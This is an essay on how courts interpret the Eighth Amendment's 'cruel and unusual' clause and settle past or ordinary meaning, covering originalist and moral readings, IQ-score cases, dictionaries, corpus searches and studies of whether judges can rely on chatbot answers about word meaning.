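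In *Atkins*, Scalia asked how the law of 1791 would have treated the defendant. That law exempted only "idiots" from punishment, meaning people who could not tell right from wrong. One old legal manual described such a person as unable to count twenty pence or to say who his parents were. The Court had estimated in *Penry* that this meant an IQ of about 25 or less, so the law of 1791 would not have exempted Atkins from execution.

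Justice Thomas reads the clause more narrowly. In *Baze v. Rees* (2008), a case about lethal injection, he argued that a method of execution violates the clause only if it is deliberately designed to inflict pain. English law had once added disembowelling and quartering to hanging for treason. These additions were still legal in 1791 but had fallen out of use, and Thomas thinks the clause was meant to stop Congress from reviving such punishments. On this view the prisoner's age or intelligence is irrelevant, because it has nothing to do with the method.

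Five justices took a similar approach to methods of execution in *Bucklew v. Precythe* (2019). Russell Bucklew had a disease that caused tumours in his throat, and he feared that Missouri's lethal injection would make him choke on his own blood. Justice Gorsuch wrote that the Constitution allows the death penalty, and that a prisoner who challenges a method must point to an available and significantly less painful alternative. He said the old forbidden punishments were unusual because they had "long fallen out of use".

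Gorsuch cited the legal scholar John Stinneford for this history, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *What Bucklew Doesn't Say*, but Stinneford's own theory would restrain governments much more. He argues that "unusual" was a term of art for a government practice that departed from "long usage", as the Legal History Blog's *Stinneford on The Original Meaning of "Unusual"* (2007) summarises. Lawyers of the period thought of the common law as custom, and took a practice's survival over generations as strong evidence that it was just and that people consented to it. A new practice had no such evidence.

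Stinneford thinks "cruel" meant unjustly harsh. According to the Legal History Blog's *Stinneford on the Original Meaning of Cruel* (2016), he holds that the word concerned the punishment's effect, not the punisher's motives, so he also rejects Thomas's requirement of a deliberate design. Together, "cruel" and "unusual" forbid a punishment that is unjustly harsh judged by long-standing practice. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, gives the same definition in its guide to the Constitution.

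Suppose a state imposed life imprisonment for overstaying a parking meter. Prison is a familiar punishment, so Scalia's reading of the clause would allow the sentence, even if it were foolish. Stinneford would compare it with how courts have long punished petty offences, and would find it both new and far too harsh. According to Georgetown Law's *Related Citations*, he thinks that neither Scalia nor the majority in cases like *Atkins* gives the word "unusual" any real effect.

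The two theories also differ on flogging. It was routine in 1791, and Scalia admitted in a 1989 article that he couldn't imagine upholding it, which he attributed to being a faint-hearted originalist. Under Stinneford's theory, he could have rejected it and still been a consistent originalist. A punishment abandoned for generations no longer has long usage behind it, so a state that revived it would be introducing something new. The sense of "unusual" stays fixed, but its extension grows as old punishments fall out of use.

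The theory fits the complaint about Oates very well. It is less certain that the public of 1791 understood "unusual" as lawyers did. The speakers who worried about racks and torture didn't need the technical sense, and in ordinary English the word meant uncommon. Originalists must therefore decide whose usage counts, as the justices did with tomatoes. It can also be hard to compare a new punishment with an old one when they are as different as a prison sentence and a public flogging, a practical difficulty that Stinneford himself discusses in *Experimental Punishments* (2019).

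### Dworkin's concept of cruelty

In the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's reading, the meaning is fixed but the founders' opinions about punishment don't matter much. He distinguished a moral *concept*, such as cruelty or fairness, from a *conception* of it, which is someone's theory of what the concept requires. In one of his examples, a boss tells a manager to hire the best-qualified applicant, confident that it will be the boss's own son. A manager who finds a better applicant but hires the son has not followed the instruction, whatever the boss expected.

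By the same reasoning, the people who banned cruel punishments banned whichever punishments really are cruel. They expected the ban to allow hanging, but their expectations about how it would apply are only evidence of its sense. If they were wrong to think hanging isn't cruel, the ban covers it.

Scalia answered that the clause enacted what Americans of 1791 considered cruel, because otherwise it would give no protection against a later and more brutal generation. That is a strong objection to the evolving-standards test, since a country that came to approve of torture could satisfy the first three steps. The objection doesn't work against Dworkin, who held that torture stays cruel however many people approve of it.

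Scalia had better evidence in the Fifth Amendment, adopted at the same time, which requires a grand jury for a "capital" crime and due process before the government takes a life. The drafters obviously expected executions to continue. But a rule about how to conduct executions doesn't guarantee that they will always be lawful, just as a rule about how to load carriages on the bridge wouldn't guarantee that carriages may always use it. Together, the two amendments show what people expected in 1791, which Dworkin never denied.

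Livermore's question about ears fits Dworkin's reading better than Scalia's, because a clause that banned only what people already condemned would not have threatened ear-cropping. But this is only one remark by one opponent. A bigger problem for Dworkin is the word "unusual", which adds little if the clause bans everything that is truly cruel. People also disagree about what is cruel, so in practice judges would have to decide, using the fourth step of the evolving-standards procedure without the other three.

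### Intellectual disability as a second moving term

*Atkins* forbade the execution of intellectually disabled people but did not define intellectual disability. The majority quoted two clinical definitions, which both required low intellectual functioning, significant trouble with everyday skills such as communication or self-care, and onset before eighteen. It left the details to the states. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026) describes how the Court later limited the states' discretion.

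Florida refused to hear further evidence from a prisoner without an IQ score of 70 or below. Freddie Lee Hall had seven admissible scores between 71 and 80. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Court held that a state must allow for the test's standard error of measurement, the typical difference between a score and the person's true level. If that error is a few points, someone who scores 71 may well have a true IQ of 70 or less.

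In *Moore v. Texas* (2017), the courts disagreed about whether to define "intellectual disability" by current or older clinical standards. The lower state judge had used the current manuals, and the Texas appeals court faulted him because it had earlier adopted a definition from 1992. The US Supreme Court sided with the current manuals. So in this area of law, "intellectual disability" works like a general reference under the reference canon, taking in later changes to the standards doctors use.

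Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting in *Moore*, wrote that clinicians should determine clinical standards but judges should determine what the Eighth Amendment requires. His objection reflects a real difficulty with combining two terms whose meanings can change. *Atkins* rested on a count of legislatures that had exempted people under their own definitions. Kansas, for example, apparently exempted only the severely disabled. If doctors later widen the diagnosis, the Constitution protects more people, although no legislature has voted to protect them.

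When doctors have simply learned more about a condition, this is no more troubling than the solvent on the bridge. But a diagnosis is partly a convention about where to draw a line, and clinicians draw it for their own purposes, such as deciding who needs support. The American Psychological Association has said that the professional consensus is not tailored to the death penalty.

### Five IQ scores and no answer

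Joseph Smith beat a man named Durk Van Dam to death during a robbery in Alabama in 1997. Alabama requires a prisoner to prove that his IQ is probably 70 or below. Smith scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74 on five tests over about four decades. The federal trial judge called it a close case. The error range of the lowest score reached down to 69, so the judge could not rule out a true IQ below 70 and went on to consider Smith's schooling and daily life. The judge found him intellectually disabled, and an appeals court agreed.

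The U.S. Supreme Court took *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) to decide how courts should weigh several IQ scores together. In May, it dismissed the case in one sentence, over four dissents. The dismissal left in place the ruling that spared Smith's life, and lower courts still have no rule for weighing multiple scores.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, explained why she was content with this. The parties agreed that no single method was required. The experts at trial, including Alabama's, had all used clinical judgement, and none had combined the scores by any of the formulas that Alabama now proposed. Three justices in the majority gave no reasons.

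In the main dissent, Justice Alito thought the lower courts had made a statistical mistake. A person's true IQ is more likely to lie near the middle of a score's error range than at its edge, so he said the judge should not have relied on the bottom of the range for the lowest score. He suggested that courts could instead use a composite of all the scores, the median, or an expert's judgement of where the scores cluster.

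These methods can give different answers. Smith's median score is 74 and his average is 74.6. A composite is lower than the average because scoring low on all five tests is rarer than scoring low on one. If each pair of tests correlates at 0.9 and the scores differ only through random error, the standard formula gives a composite of about 73.5, with a 95 percent range from roughly 69 to 78. Alito would let a court reject the claim only if the whole range is above 70. That happens if the correlation is 0.95, and Smith could then lose on the composite alone.

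Roberts and Gorsuch joined Alito's opinion except for its analysis of the lower courts' mistakes. Alito accepted *Atkins* for the sake of argument but warned that, without workable rules, the Court should expect requests to overrule it. Thomas, in a separate dissent that nobody joined, wanted to overrule it now. He added that the Court has already stopped using evolving standards to decide what the amendment means, and listed six decisions since 2019, including *Bucklew*, that don't use them. The test certainly comes up less often now. Steiker noticed that the phrase came up once in more than two hours of oral argument in *Hamm*. But no majority has rejected the test, and *Atkins*, *Roper* and *Graham* still bind lower courts.

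### Executing a seventeen-year-old

The table shows whether executing a person for a murder committed at seventeen is cruel and unusual under each reading at three dates, assuming an ordinary method of execution.

| Reading | What decides the question | 1791 | 1989 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalia | What the law condemned in 1791 | No | No | No |
| Thomas | Whether the method is meant to torture | No | No | No |
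| Stinneford | Harshness measured against long usage | No | Probably not | Arguable |
| Evolving standards | Counts, trend and the judges' own view | No | No | Yes |
| Dworkin | Whether it really is cruel | Yes, if *Roper*'s moral reasons are sound | The same | The same |

The common law of 1791 treated anyone fourteen or older as an adult for this purpose, and in theory allowed the execution of a seven-year-old. Justice Stevens used this against originalism in *Roper*, writing that if the amendment's meaning had been frozen, it would not protect seven-year-olds today. His argument is a reason to doubt the constraint principle, but it is not evidence that the phrase meant something else in 1791.

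States executed 22 people between 1985 and 2003 for crimes they committed before turning eighteen. On Dworkin's reading, if *Roper*'s reasoning about immaturity is right, all 22 executions were unconstitutional when they took place. Under the evolving-standards test, the early ones were lawful, and the last few may not have been, depending on when the consensus formed.

Stinneford's reading is the hardest to apply. Executing seventeen-year-olds had a long history, but by 2005 only three states had done it in the previous ten years, and it isn't obvious how rare a practice must become, or for how long, before its usage counts as broken. No such execution has taken place for more than twenty years, but the Supreme Court has forbidden them since 2005, so the gap is weak evidence of whether Americans would have given them up on their own.

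## Establishing past usage from dictionaries, text collections and surveys

Whether Americans in 1791 understood "unusual" as lawyers did is a factual question about language, and a modern reader's instinct is poor evidence for the answer. The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in civil suits over more than twenty dollars. Most readers today picture the modern banknote, but the dollar of 1791 was almost certainly a Spanish silver coin. The law professor Kevin Tobia, who takes this example from Solum, warns in *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (2020) that instincts about language feel compelling even when they are wrong. People also tend to overestimate how many others share their understanding of a word, so one judge's instinct isn't a safe guide even to present-day English.

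Judges therefore look for records of past usage, mostly in dictionaries, and some now search large collections of old text. Researchers have begun to test both methods by surveying the public.

### What a dictionary entry can prove

To write an entry, lexicographers collect examples of a word in use, sort them into senses and define each one. The entry includes rare senses, which is useful to readers because the use that puzzled them may well be rare. But a judge needs to know which sense the word had in a particular sentence, and a list of senses can't settle that. The order of the senses is not much help, since some editors put the oldest first rather than the most common.

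A dictionary entry from the right period therefore shows that a word could be used in a particular sense. Such entries helped to decide *New Prime*, but not the railroad tax case, where each side found its sense of "money" in dictionaries of the 1930s.

It is hard to tell from a dictionary when a word gained a new sense. Editors work from published texts and may carry an old entry through several editions, so a new sense can circulate for years before a dictionary records it. Tobia notes that two of the leading early dictionaries of English came out in 1755 and 1828, and the US Constitution was written between those dates. Some compilers also wrote down how they thought people should use a word.

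Justice Gray consulted dictionaries in *Nix* only to jog his memory. Krishnakumar observes in *MetaRules for Ordinary Meaning* (2021) that today's courts use them as supposedly neutral, and sometimes decisive, evidence. James Brudney and Lawrence Baum found in *Oasis or Mirage* (2013) that US Supreme Court justices almost always cited only one or two dictionaries in a case, often departed from their preferred brands, and seemed to treat general and legal dictionaries as interchangeable. The justices also had no consistent policy on whether to use an edition from the time of enactment or a current one. Justices who emphasise a law's purpose did this about as often as those who emphasise its text.

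A judge with a dozen dictionaries, each giving several senses of a word, can usually find a definition that supports whichever side she prefers. Critics call this "dictionary shopping". She could guard against it by choosing the dictionaries and the date before looking up the word, and then reporting every sense she finds.

### Guns in glove compartments

A *corpus* is a searchable collection of texts, such as newspapers, novels and letters, usually with a date on each. Lawyers mainly run two kinds of search. A *collocation* search lists the words that appear most often near the chosen word. A *keyword-in-context* search shows every occurrence with a few words on either side, so that a researcher can read each one and note which sense the writer meant. Unlike a dictionary, this gives some idea of how common each sense was.

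Justice Breyer tried an informal version in *Muscarello v. United States* (1998). Frank Muscarello had driven marijuana to a sale in his truck, with a handgun locked in the glove compartment. Federal law added five years to the sentence of anyone who "uses or carries a firearm" during a drug crime, and the question was whether he had carried the gun or merely transported it. Breyer relied on dictionaries, the Bible, *Robinson Crusoe* and the origin of "carry" in a Latin word for a cart. He also searched newspaper databases for sentences containing forms of "carry", "vehicle" and "weapon". He found thousands, and a sample suggested that perhaps more than a third were about carrying guns in cars. Muscarello lost by five votes to four. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, wondered what the other two-thirds of the sentences had meant, and thought "carries a firearm" meant having it on one's person.

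A worse problem with the search is that Breyer looked only at sentences that mentioned a vehicle. Suppose newspapers printed 10,000 sentences about people carrying weapons, of which 300 mentioned a vehicle and 100 of those were about guns stowed in cars. Breyer would have found the car sense in a third of his sample, although it might account for little more than 1 percent of the total. His result shows that journalists sometimes wrote this way, but not how often.

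Thomas Lee, a former justice of Utah's Supreme Court, and Stephen Mouritsen are the main advocates of using corpora in American courts. They recall in *The Corpus and the Critics* (2021) that they first proposed the method, in a student article and a judicial opinion, to make up for the failings of dictionaries, word origins and judges' intuition. In *Judging Ordinary Meaning* (2018), they repeated Breyer's search without requiring the results to mention a vehicle. Many results were unclear, since "he was carrying a gun when police stopped him" could mean the gun was on his person or in his car. Among the results they could classify, people carried guns on their persons far more often than in cars.

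This corrects Breyer's sampling but doesn't show that he decided the case wrongly. A man with a pistol in his glove compartment may still be carrying it, in a less usual way. Lee and Mouritsen themselves point out that judges have used "ordinary meaning" for several things, from a possible sense of a word to its most common one. A judge can't learn from a frequency count which of these the law requires.

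### "Bear arms" and "sanitation"

In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the Second Amendment's right to "keep and bear arms" is not limited to people serving in a militia. Justice Scalia, writing for a majority of five, took "bear arms" to mean carrying weapons in case of a confrontation, and quoted Justice Ginsburg's dissent in *Muscarello* in support. He accepted that the phrase could also be a military idiom, but thought it clearly had that sense only when followed by "against".

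Ten years later, Brigham Young University released two large corpora of early English and American texts. The linguist Dennis Baron searched them and found about 1,500 uses of "bear arms" from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. All but a handful referred to war, soldiering or other organised armed action. This is good evidence against Scalia's claim that the phrase had a clearly military meaning only when followed by "against".

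The count is weaker evidence that "bear arms" could not be used in any other sense. The surviving texts include many official papers and letters by public men, who often wrote about militias, while farmers who shot crows seldom wrote about their guns. In 1787 a group of Pennsylvanians who opposed the Constitution demanded a right to bear arms in defence of themselves and their state, "or for the purpose of killing game". So at least some Americans could use the phrase for hunting. They may have been stretching its usual meaning, but we can't establish that from a count in which their demand is one of a handful of exceptions.

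A federal judge in Florida ran a similar search in *Health Freedom Defense Fund v. Biden* (2022), a challenge to the rule requiring passengers to wear masks on planes, trains and buses. The government relied on a 1944 law that allows measures such as "inspection, fumigation, disinfection, sanitation, pest extermination". Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle asked whether "sanitation" meant only cleaning something or also keeping it clean. She searched the Corpus of Historical American English for the years 1930 to 1944 and got 507 results. Most were about cleaning, often in connection with rubbish, sewage or plumbing. Only around 5 percent used the word for keeping something clean. She concluded that masks were not sanitation because they do not clean anything, and she struck down the rule. An appeals court later set her judgment aside because the rule had expired.

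But 5 percent of 507 is about 25 examples, enough to show that people of the time did use the word in the wider sense. The count also depends on how the reader labels each line. A sewer keeps a town clean at least as much as it cleans it, so another reader might have counted many of the same lines under the wider sense. Mizelle's argument from the neighbouring words was better and didn't require a count, since fumigation and disinfection are things one does to a dirty place.

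### Testing the tools with a made-up word

Tobia calls it the Nonappearance Fallacy to infer that a word excludes some use because that use is missing from a corpus. His experiments show how easily people can go wrong in this way. He took "vehicle", the first example in Lee and Mouritsen's article, along with the dictionary definition they mention and the corpus searches they recommend. He then recruited 206 people online and divided them at random into three groups:

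- The first group saw only the word "vehicle" and relied on their own understanding of it.
- The second saw a definition, "a means of carrying or transporting something" or "an agent of transmission", but were told that it defined an invented word, "ailac".
- The third saw the corpus results, also with "ailac" in place of "vehicle". These consisted of common neighbours such as "electric", "motor" and "parking", and several lines of context.

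Everyone then answered yes or no for the same ten things, including a car, a bus, a bicycle, an aeroplane and a toy car. The invented word kept the second and third groups from relying on what they already knew about vehicles.

Most people in the first group, and most of those given the definition, counted bicycles, aeroplanes and golf carts as vehicles. Most of those given the corpus results did not, and only about half of them counted even a bus. The dictionary group's answers were fairly close to the first group's in this test, but across the experiments people using dictionaries sometimes applied the term too broadly and accepted roller skates. Verdicts based on either tool differed from people's own judgements 20 to 35 percent of the time on average, and 80 to 100 percent of the time for the hardest examples. Law students and US judges gave much the same answers as everyone else, and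 the pattern held for other terms.

In a second experiment, 82 people separately rated how far they agreed that each thing was "technically" a vehicle and that it was a "prototypical" one. The dictionary group's earlier answers had followed the "technically" ratings more closely, and the corpus group's had followed the "prototypical" ratings. So dictionaries err by including too much, because a broad definition covers anything that technically qualifies, while corpora err by including too little, because frequent usage draws attention to the most typical cases.

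The absence of a use from a corpus means more if writers had many occasions for it and were likely to choose that word. Suppose writers had *n* occasions to mention some thing and, if the word covered it, would have used the word each time with probability *p*. If the occasions are independent, the chance of finding no such use is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With fifty occasions and a *p* of 10 percent, that is about half a percent, so finding none would be strong evidence that the word didn't cover the thing. But people writing about an aeroplane nearly always call it an aeroplane rather than a vehicle. If *p* is one in a thousand, there is a 95 percent chance of finding no such use in fifty occasions, even though aeroplanes are vehicles. For "bear arms", a researcher would therefore need to collect passages about people carrying guns to hunt or protect themselves, and see what words the writers used for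 it.

Tobia's design puts both dictionaries and text collections at a disadvantage. His participants had only the dictionary definition or the printout from the text collection, whereas a real judge knows English and can reject a silly result. His first experiment also tested only one definition of "vehicle", a very broad one. But if judges overrule a tool whenever it contradicts their intuition, the tool adds less than the judges claim.

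He argues that the problem is probably worse for old texts, because old dictionaries are smaller and came out less often, and old corpora contain less text. Someone in 2220 using a 2020 dictionary might conclude that we thought roller skates were vehicles, and no one from our time would be alive to correct her.

Other researchers have since asked the public about the wording of laws to see whether judges identified the ordinary meaning correctly. *Testing Textualism's "Ordinary Meaning"* (2022) describes this work. Surveys have their own errors, because the answers depend on how much context the question gives. For example, people may agree that a bicycle is a vehicle and still not expect a park ranger to stop a child on one. Surveys also take time and money, and some judges have tried asking chatbots instead. Above all, nobody can survey the readers of 1791, but a survey can check a method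 on present-day English, where we know the answers, before anyone relies on it for the past.

### Measuring drift by computer

Computational linguists try to detect changes of meaning without reading every line. The usual method relies on the tendency of words with similar meanings to have similar neighbours. A program processes all the texts from one decade and gives each word a *vector*, a list of numbers that depends on the words around it, then does the same for another decade. Each run orients its set of vectors arbitrarily, so the researcher rotates one whole set to match the other as closely as possible. If *v*₁ and *v*₂ are a word's vectors from the two decades after the rotation, then 1 − cos(*v*₁, *v*₂) measures how much the word's direction has changed, with zero meaning that the vectors point the same way.

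This works well for large changes. William Hamilton, Jure Leskovec and Dan Jurafsky used it in 2016 to trace how the meaning of "broadcast" changed from sowing seed to transmitting radio programmes. They also reported that common words change more slowly than rare ones and that words with many senses change faster.

A year later Haim Dubossarsky, Daphna Weinshall and Eitan Grossman tested these patterns by shuffling the texts so that each supposed decade was a random mixture of years. This removed any real change between decades, but the method still found some, and rare words again seemed to change more because the method had less data on them. Both patterns were largely artefacts of word frequency.

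Many words will also seem to have changed meaning if a library's holdings from one decade include more science and fewer sermons. Scanning software often misreads the long "s" in old print as an "f", so "same" becomes "fame".

A lawyer can't tell from a shift in a word's vector whether the word's sense has changed or only the things it describes. Between 1880 and 1920, for example, the neighbours of "carriage" might shift from "horse" and "hay" towards "motor" and "petrol", and the vector would move in either case. Researchers can still use these shifts to decide which words to look at more closely.

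### The same records in the birthright-citizenship case

Interpreters can disagree even when they have read many of the same old texts, as the justices did in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Barbara* (2026), so better access to those texts may not settle a dispute. The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, makes citizens of everyone born in the United States "and subject to the jurisdiction thereof". In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to stop treating children born there as citizens if the mother was in the country unlawfully or temporarily and the father was neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident.

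Six justices voted against the order, but Justice Kavanaugh did so only because it conflicted with a statute. The vote on the Constitution's meaning was therefore five to four. *In birthright citizenship opinions, a major constitutional disagreement* (Coyle, 2026) describes this split as particularly striking.

Chief Justice Roberts, for the majority, took "jurisdiction" to mean the power to govern people within the country. He cited a Webster's dictionary of 1865, which defined it as the power "of governing or legislating", and an 1812 decision in which foreigners visiting on private business were subject to American jurisdiction. Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, argued that a person was "subject to the jurisdiction" of the government of his domicile, or permanent home. That government controlled matters such as his marriage, estate and personal taxes, and Thomas found court decisions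 that used the phrase this way, including one from 1860. He accepted that "jurisdiction" could also mean mere power over a territory. Both senses were therefore in use in 1868, and a dictionary could not show which one was meant.

The two opinions also read several other records in opposite ways:

| Record | Roberts | Thomas |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General Bates wrote in 1862 that anyone born in the country is "prima facie" a citizen | The exceptions were few, such as diplomats' children | Birthplace was likewise only "prima facie" evidence of domicile |
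| Senator Howard said in 1866 that the clause declared existing law | Existing law was the English rule of citizenship by birth on the soil | Existing law also required domicile |
| Representative Wilson said in 1866 that "it may be" that children of "temporary sojourners" were an exception | The remark was ambiguous, and clear statements of the English rule were far more common | The remark confirmed the exception |
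| Officials in 1872 considered a man born in New York to Austrian visitors | They said he was originally American | They ruled that he was not an American citizen |

Both are right about the Austrian. The attorney general wrote that the Austrian was "originally clothed with American nationality", and the secretary of state then concluded that he was no longer American, or at least not American. If he was a citizen at birth and lost his citizenship by living in Austria, the case favours Roberts.

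Roberts also counted uses of "domicile". The word appears twice in the debates on the citizenship provision of the Civil Rights Act of 1866, the forerunner of the clause, and in only one speech in the debates on the clause itself. This is a better argument from silence than the one based on the missing aeroplanes, because legislators who were making citizenship depend on domicile would have had good reason to discuss it. But they could have discussed it in other words, which a search for "domicile" would miss. For example, the senator who introduced the Act's citizenship provision said that Congress would have no right to make citizens of "persons temporarily resident" in the country.

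Thomas quotes Howard as saying that the clause would not include people born in the country "who are foreigners, aliens, who belong to the families of embassadors or foreign ministers". If this is a list, it excludes the children of all foreigners, even the children of settled immigrants, whom Thomas counts as citizens. If the later words explain the earlier ones, it excludes only diplomats' families. Thomas's evidence from the State Department is stronger. In 1885 the department refused to recognise Richard Greisser as a citizen, although he was born in Ohio, because his father was domiciled in Germany and Greisser had been subject to a foreign power "on his birth". Unlike the Austrian's case, this refusal can't be explained by a loss of citizenship after birth.

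But 1885 is seventeen years after ratification, and Roberts argued that officials and scholars had by then begun to promote a new theory of the clause. Thomas pointed to earlier signs of his reading, among them an 1870 statute that again limited citizenship to people "not subject to any foreign power". Roberts replied that this wording raised more questions than it answered, which is one of the weaker parts of his opinion. How much weight to give evidence from two, five or seventeen years after ratification is a matter of judgement, and finding more of it would not remove the disagreement.

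The other dissenters used different tests. Justice Alito thought a child had to owe allegiance solely to the United States at birth, which isn't the same as having a home there. Kavanaugh objected to treating the exceptions recognised in an 1898 precedent, such as diplomats' children, as a closed list. He would have let Congress add similar ones for conditions the drafters could not fully have anticipated, including large-scale illegal immigration. In his view, the old exceptions all involved parents who were citizens of other nations and not of the United States. Roberts replied that this also described the parents of the man who won the 1898 case, and Kavanaugh agreed that the man had deserved to win. They disagreed about how broadly to state the principle behind the exceptions, which is the level-of-generality problem again.

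Roberts called the evidence for a domicile rule "scant", while Thomas called it "substantial" and counted as support some documents that Roberts had cited against the rule.

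## Language models as evidence of ordinary and past meaning

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns to predict the next word by training on more text than any judge could read. Some judges have therefore wondered whether they could use one to find a word's ordinary meaning without the work of a corpus search or the cost of a survey.

### A trampoline in Alabama

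James Snell, a landscaper, installed an in-ground trampoline in a client's back yard in Alabama. A girl later fell off it and was injured, and her father sued. Snell's insurance covered injuries arising from "landscaping", which the policy did not define, and the insurer refused to defend him. In *James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*, Branch (2024), writing for a federal appeals court, ruled against Snell because he had answered "no" when the application form asked whether he put up playground equipment. The court therefore did not have to decide what "landscaping" meant.

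Judge Kevin Newsom agreed, but wrote separately about the hours he had spent on the meaning of "landscaping" before it became clear that the case could be decided that way. Dictionaries had not given him a single test. Requiring the work to be natural would exclude walkways, and requiring it to be decorative would exclude regrading a yard to keep the basement dry. He thought photographs of the trampoline didn't look like landscaping, but he couldn't say why. A clerk then asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning. ChatGPT's definition included changes to land for "aesthetic or practical purposes", such as adding paths and fences. When asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping, ChatGPT answered that it could be, and Google's Bard answered that it depended on the definition.

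Newsom gave several reasons for taking such answers seriously. Models train on hundreds of billions of words, from novels to comment threads, and can use context to distinguish a baseball bat from the animal. They are also cheap to use, and a judge can publish the exact question and answer, whereas judges rarely explain why they chose one dictionary definition over another.

He also had reservations, and his conclusion on whether models might be useful was "a pretty firm 'maybe'". He noted that models sometimes invent facts, that people with little internet access contribute less to the training text, and that a lawyer might try one question after another until the answer suits her client. He came to think that only his general question was proper, and that asking about the trampoline may have been a mistake. He advised judges to try several wordings and several models and to report all the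 answers.

Later in 2024, *United States v. Deleon* raised the question of whether people threatened with a gun are "physically restrained". *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Newsom again asked for the ordinary meaning, and suggested that language models could help to "triangulate" it alongside dictionaries. According to the law-firm blog Policyholder Pulse, he has also written that "it would be myopic to ignore" the models.

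Triangulation requires independent sources, and the chatbots in *Snell* may not have been independent. Snell's brief had quoted Wikipedia, which defined landscaping as any activity that "modifies the visible features of an area of land". ChatGPT's answer began with "altering the visible features of an area of land", and Bard's used almost the same words. Both were probably repeating a definition that Newsom already had. Purushothama and colleagues suspect that models' plausible answers about meaning often draw on what people say *about* words, in dictionaries and online forums, rather than on how people use them.

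### Fifteen models and nine wordings

Their study tests how stable the answers are and whether they match what people think. It uses 138 short scenarios based on real insurance policies, each about whether a loss is covered. In an earlier experiment, more than 1,300 American native speakers had judged the same scenarios, about thirty per scenario.

The researchers put the scenarios to GPT-4 and fourteen models that anyone can download, from the Llama, OLMo, Mistral and Gemma families plus the older GPT-2. Some had only learned to predict text, while others had also been trained to follow instructions. For each scenario, the researchers asked in nine different wordings how ordinary speakers would understand a key word and whether the policyholder was therefore covered. Some wordings swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes" or asked whether the policyholder was *not* covered. Others asked whether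 the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, or offered two options in either order. The researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to the possible answers as its first word.

A consistent speaker would give the same verdict in all nine wordings, but this happened in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. Deciding each verdict by coin toss would have produced about eight. One reason is that some models nearly always gave the same answer. If a model always outputs "yes", its verdict changes from covered to not covered when the question is reversed. On the plain yes-or-no question, three models gave the same verdict in all 138 scenarios. In the largest instruction-trained Llama, changing "do you agree that he is covered" to "not covered" shifted the share of "covered" verdicts by 46 percentage points.

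The overall figure understates GPT-4's consistency. In 125 of the 138 scenarios, it gave the same verdict for at least seven of the nine wordings. Some wordings would confuse people too, such as asking whether one disagrees that someone is not covered. But even after the researchers dropped the four most troublesome wordings, the verdicts for the remaining five matched in only a third of all combinations. A lawyer who wanted a particular answer would have had a good chance of finding a wording that produced it.

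The researchers compared the models with people by fitting a straight line relating the share of people who said "covered" to the difference between the model's probabilities for "covered" and "not covered". *R*² is the proportion of the variation in people's answers that the line accounts for. With its best wording, GPT-4 reached an *R*² of 0.60 and the largest instruction-trained Llama 0.52. No other model got above 0.27. A value of 0.60 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77, which the researchers call moderate and too weak for deciding cases. GPT-4 matched the majority in only 83 percent of scenarios, even when the researchers used people's answers to choose the best cut-off. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority in 61 percent.

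One of GPT-4's worst misses may be partly due to the wording of the question. An artist fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Her policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", but only 17 percent of people did. The question asked GPT-4 to consider how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source", and a bathtub surely is one. People may have said no because paint isn't water. If so, GPT-4 understood "internal source" correctly even though it got the insurance claim wrong.

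### Newer models, and judges as the yardstick

The study came out in October 2025, and all its models are now old. The researchers deliberately chose mostly lightly trained models because Newsom's argument relied on the amount of training text. Their results are good evidence against that argument but poor evidence about today's chatbots.

Dawson Petersen and two colleagues have since tested GPT-5 on similar material with new human answers. Purushothama and colleagues, two of whom worked on this follow-up, report that GPT-5 was fairly robust to rewording when it reasoned before answering, but its match with human judgement was still lacking. The follow-up's title, listed on Georgetown University's *Academic Research* page, says that reasoning models "can diverge from human consensus". So newer models may largely avoid the instability but still differ from people in their judgements.

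The results in *Prompting from the bench* should also be compared with how well judges do. In *Traditional and Computational Canons*, Martínez (2025) asked 4,533 non-lawyers and 2,373 lawyers how they read the disputed words in 180 real cases where a judge had claimed to follow the plain meaning. About three-quarters of respondents tended to agree on one reading, and the court had chosen that reading in four out of five cases. Leading AI models predicted the consensus about as well as the judges had.

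Purushothama and colleagues reply that a judge should hesitate to use a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time and gives no reliable warning of when. That is fair, but the judges in the 180 disputes were wrong about as often. A model that is only as accurate as a judge can still help her if it errs in different cases, though if it errs in the same ones, its agreement will only make her more confident in her mistakes.

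*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) also defends the use of models, responding to Jonathan Choi's finding that their answers varied widely across 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes. It objects that Choi measured how much the answers varied but not how often the verdict changed. If a model's probability of "covered" moves between 70 and 95 percent, for example, the policyholder wins every time. This is a reasonable objection to Choi's measure, but *Prompting from the bench* counted changed verdicts and found many. *Generative Gap Filling* also argues that lawyers can learn when to distrust a model because its uncertainty can be measured. They would first need to know that the uncertainty matches the error rate, which the first-word probabilities in the insurance study do not establish.

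### Usage, verdicts and law

The bathtub scenario mixes up how people use a phrase with how they would decide a claim. Neither is the same as the question of what the law is. The three questions can have different answers, and bumble bees in California are an example. People don't call bees "fish," but many might say that a law against extinction should protect rare bees, and a bumble bee can count as a fish under California's endangered species law. A chatbot asked only "Is a bumble bee a fish?" could answer any of the three questions, and a reader might not know which.

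*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) similarly separates people's judgments about what someone said or signalled, what is fair, and what a court would do. In the human experiment it builds on, people rated an agreement's legal enforceability highest, the other party's consent lower, and the agreement's fairness lowest. A model could therefore match people's judgments closely on one of these questions and poorly on another.

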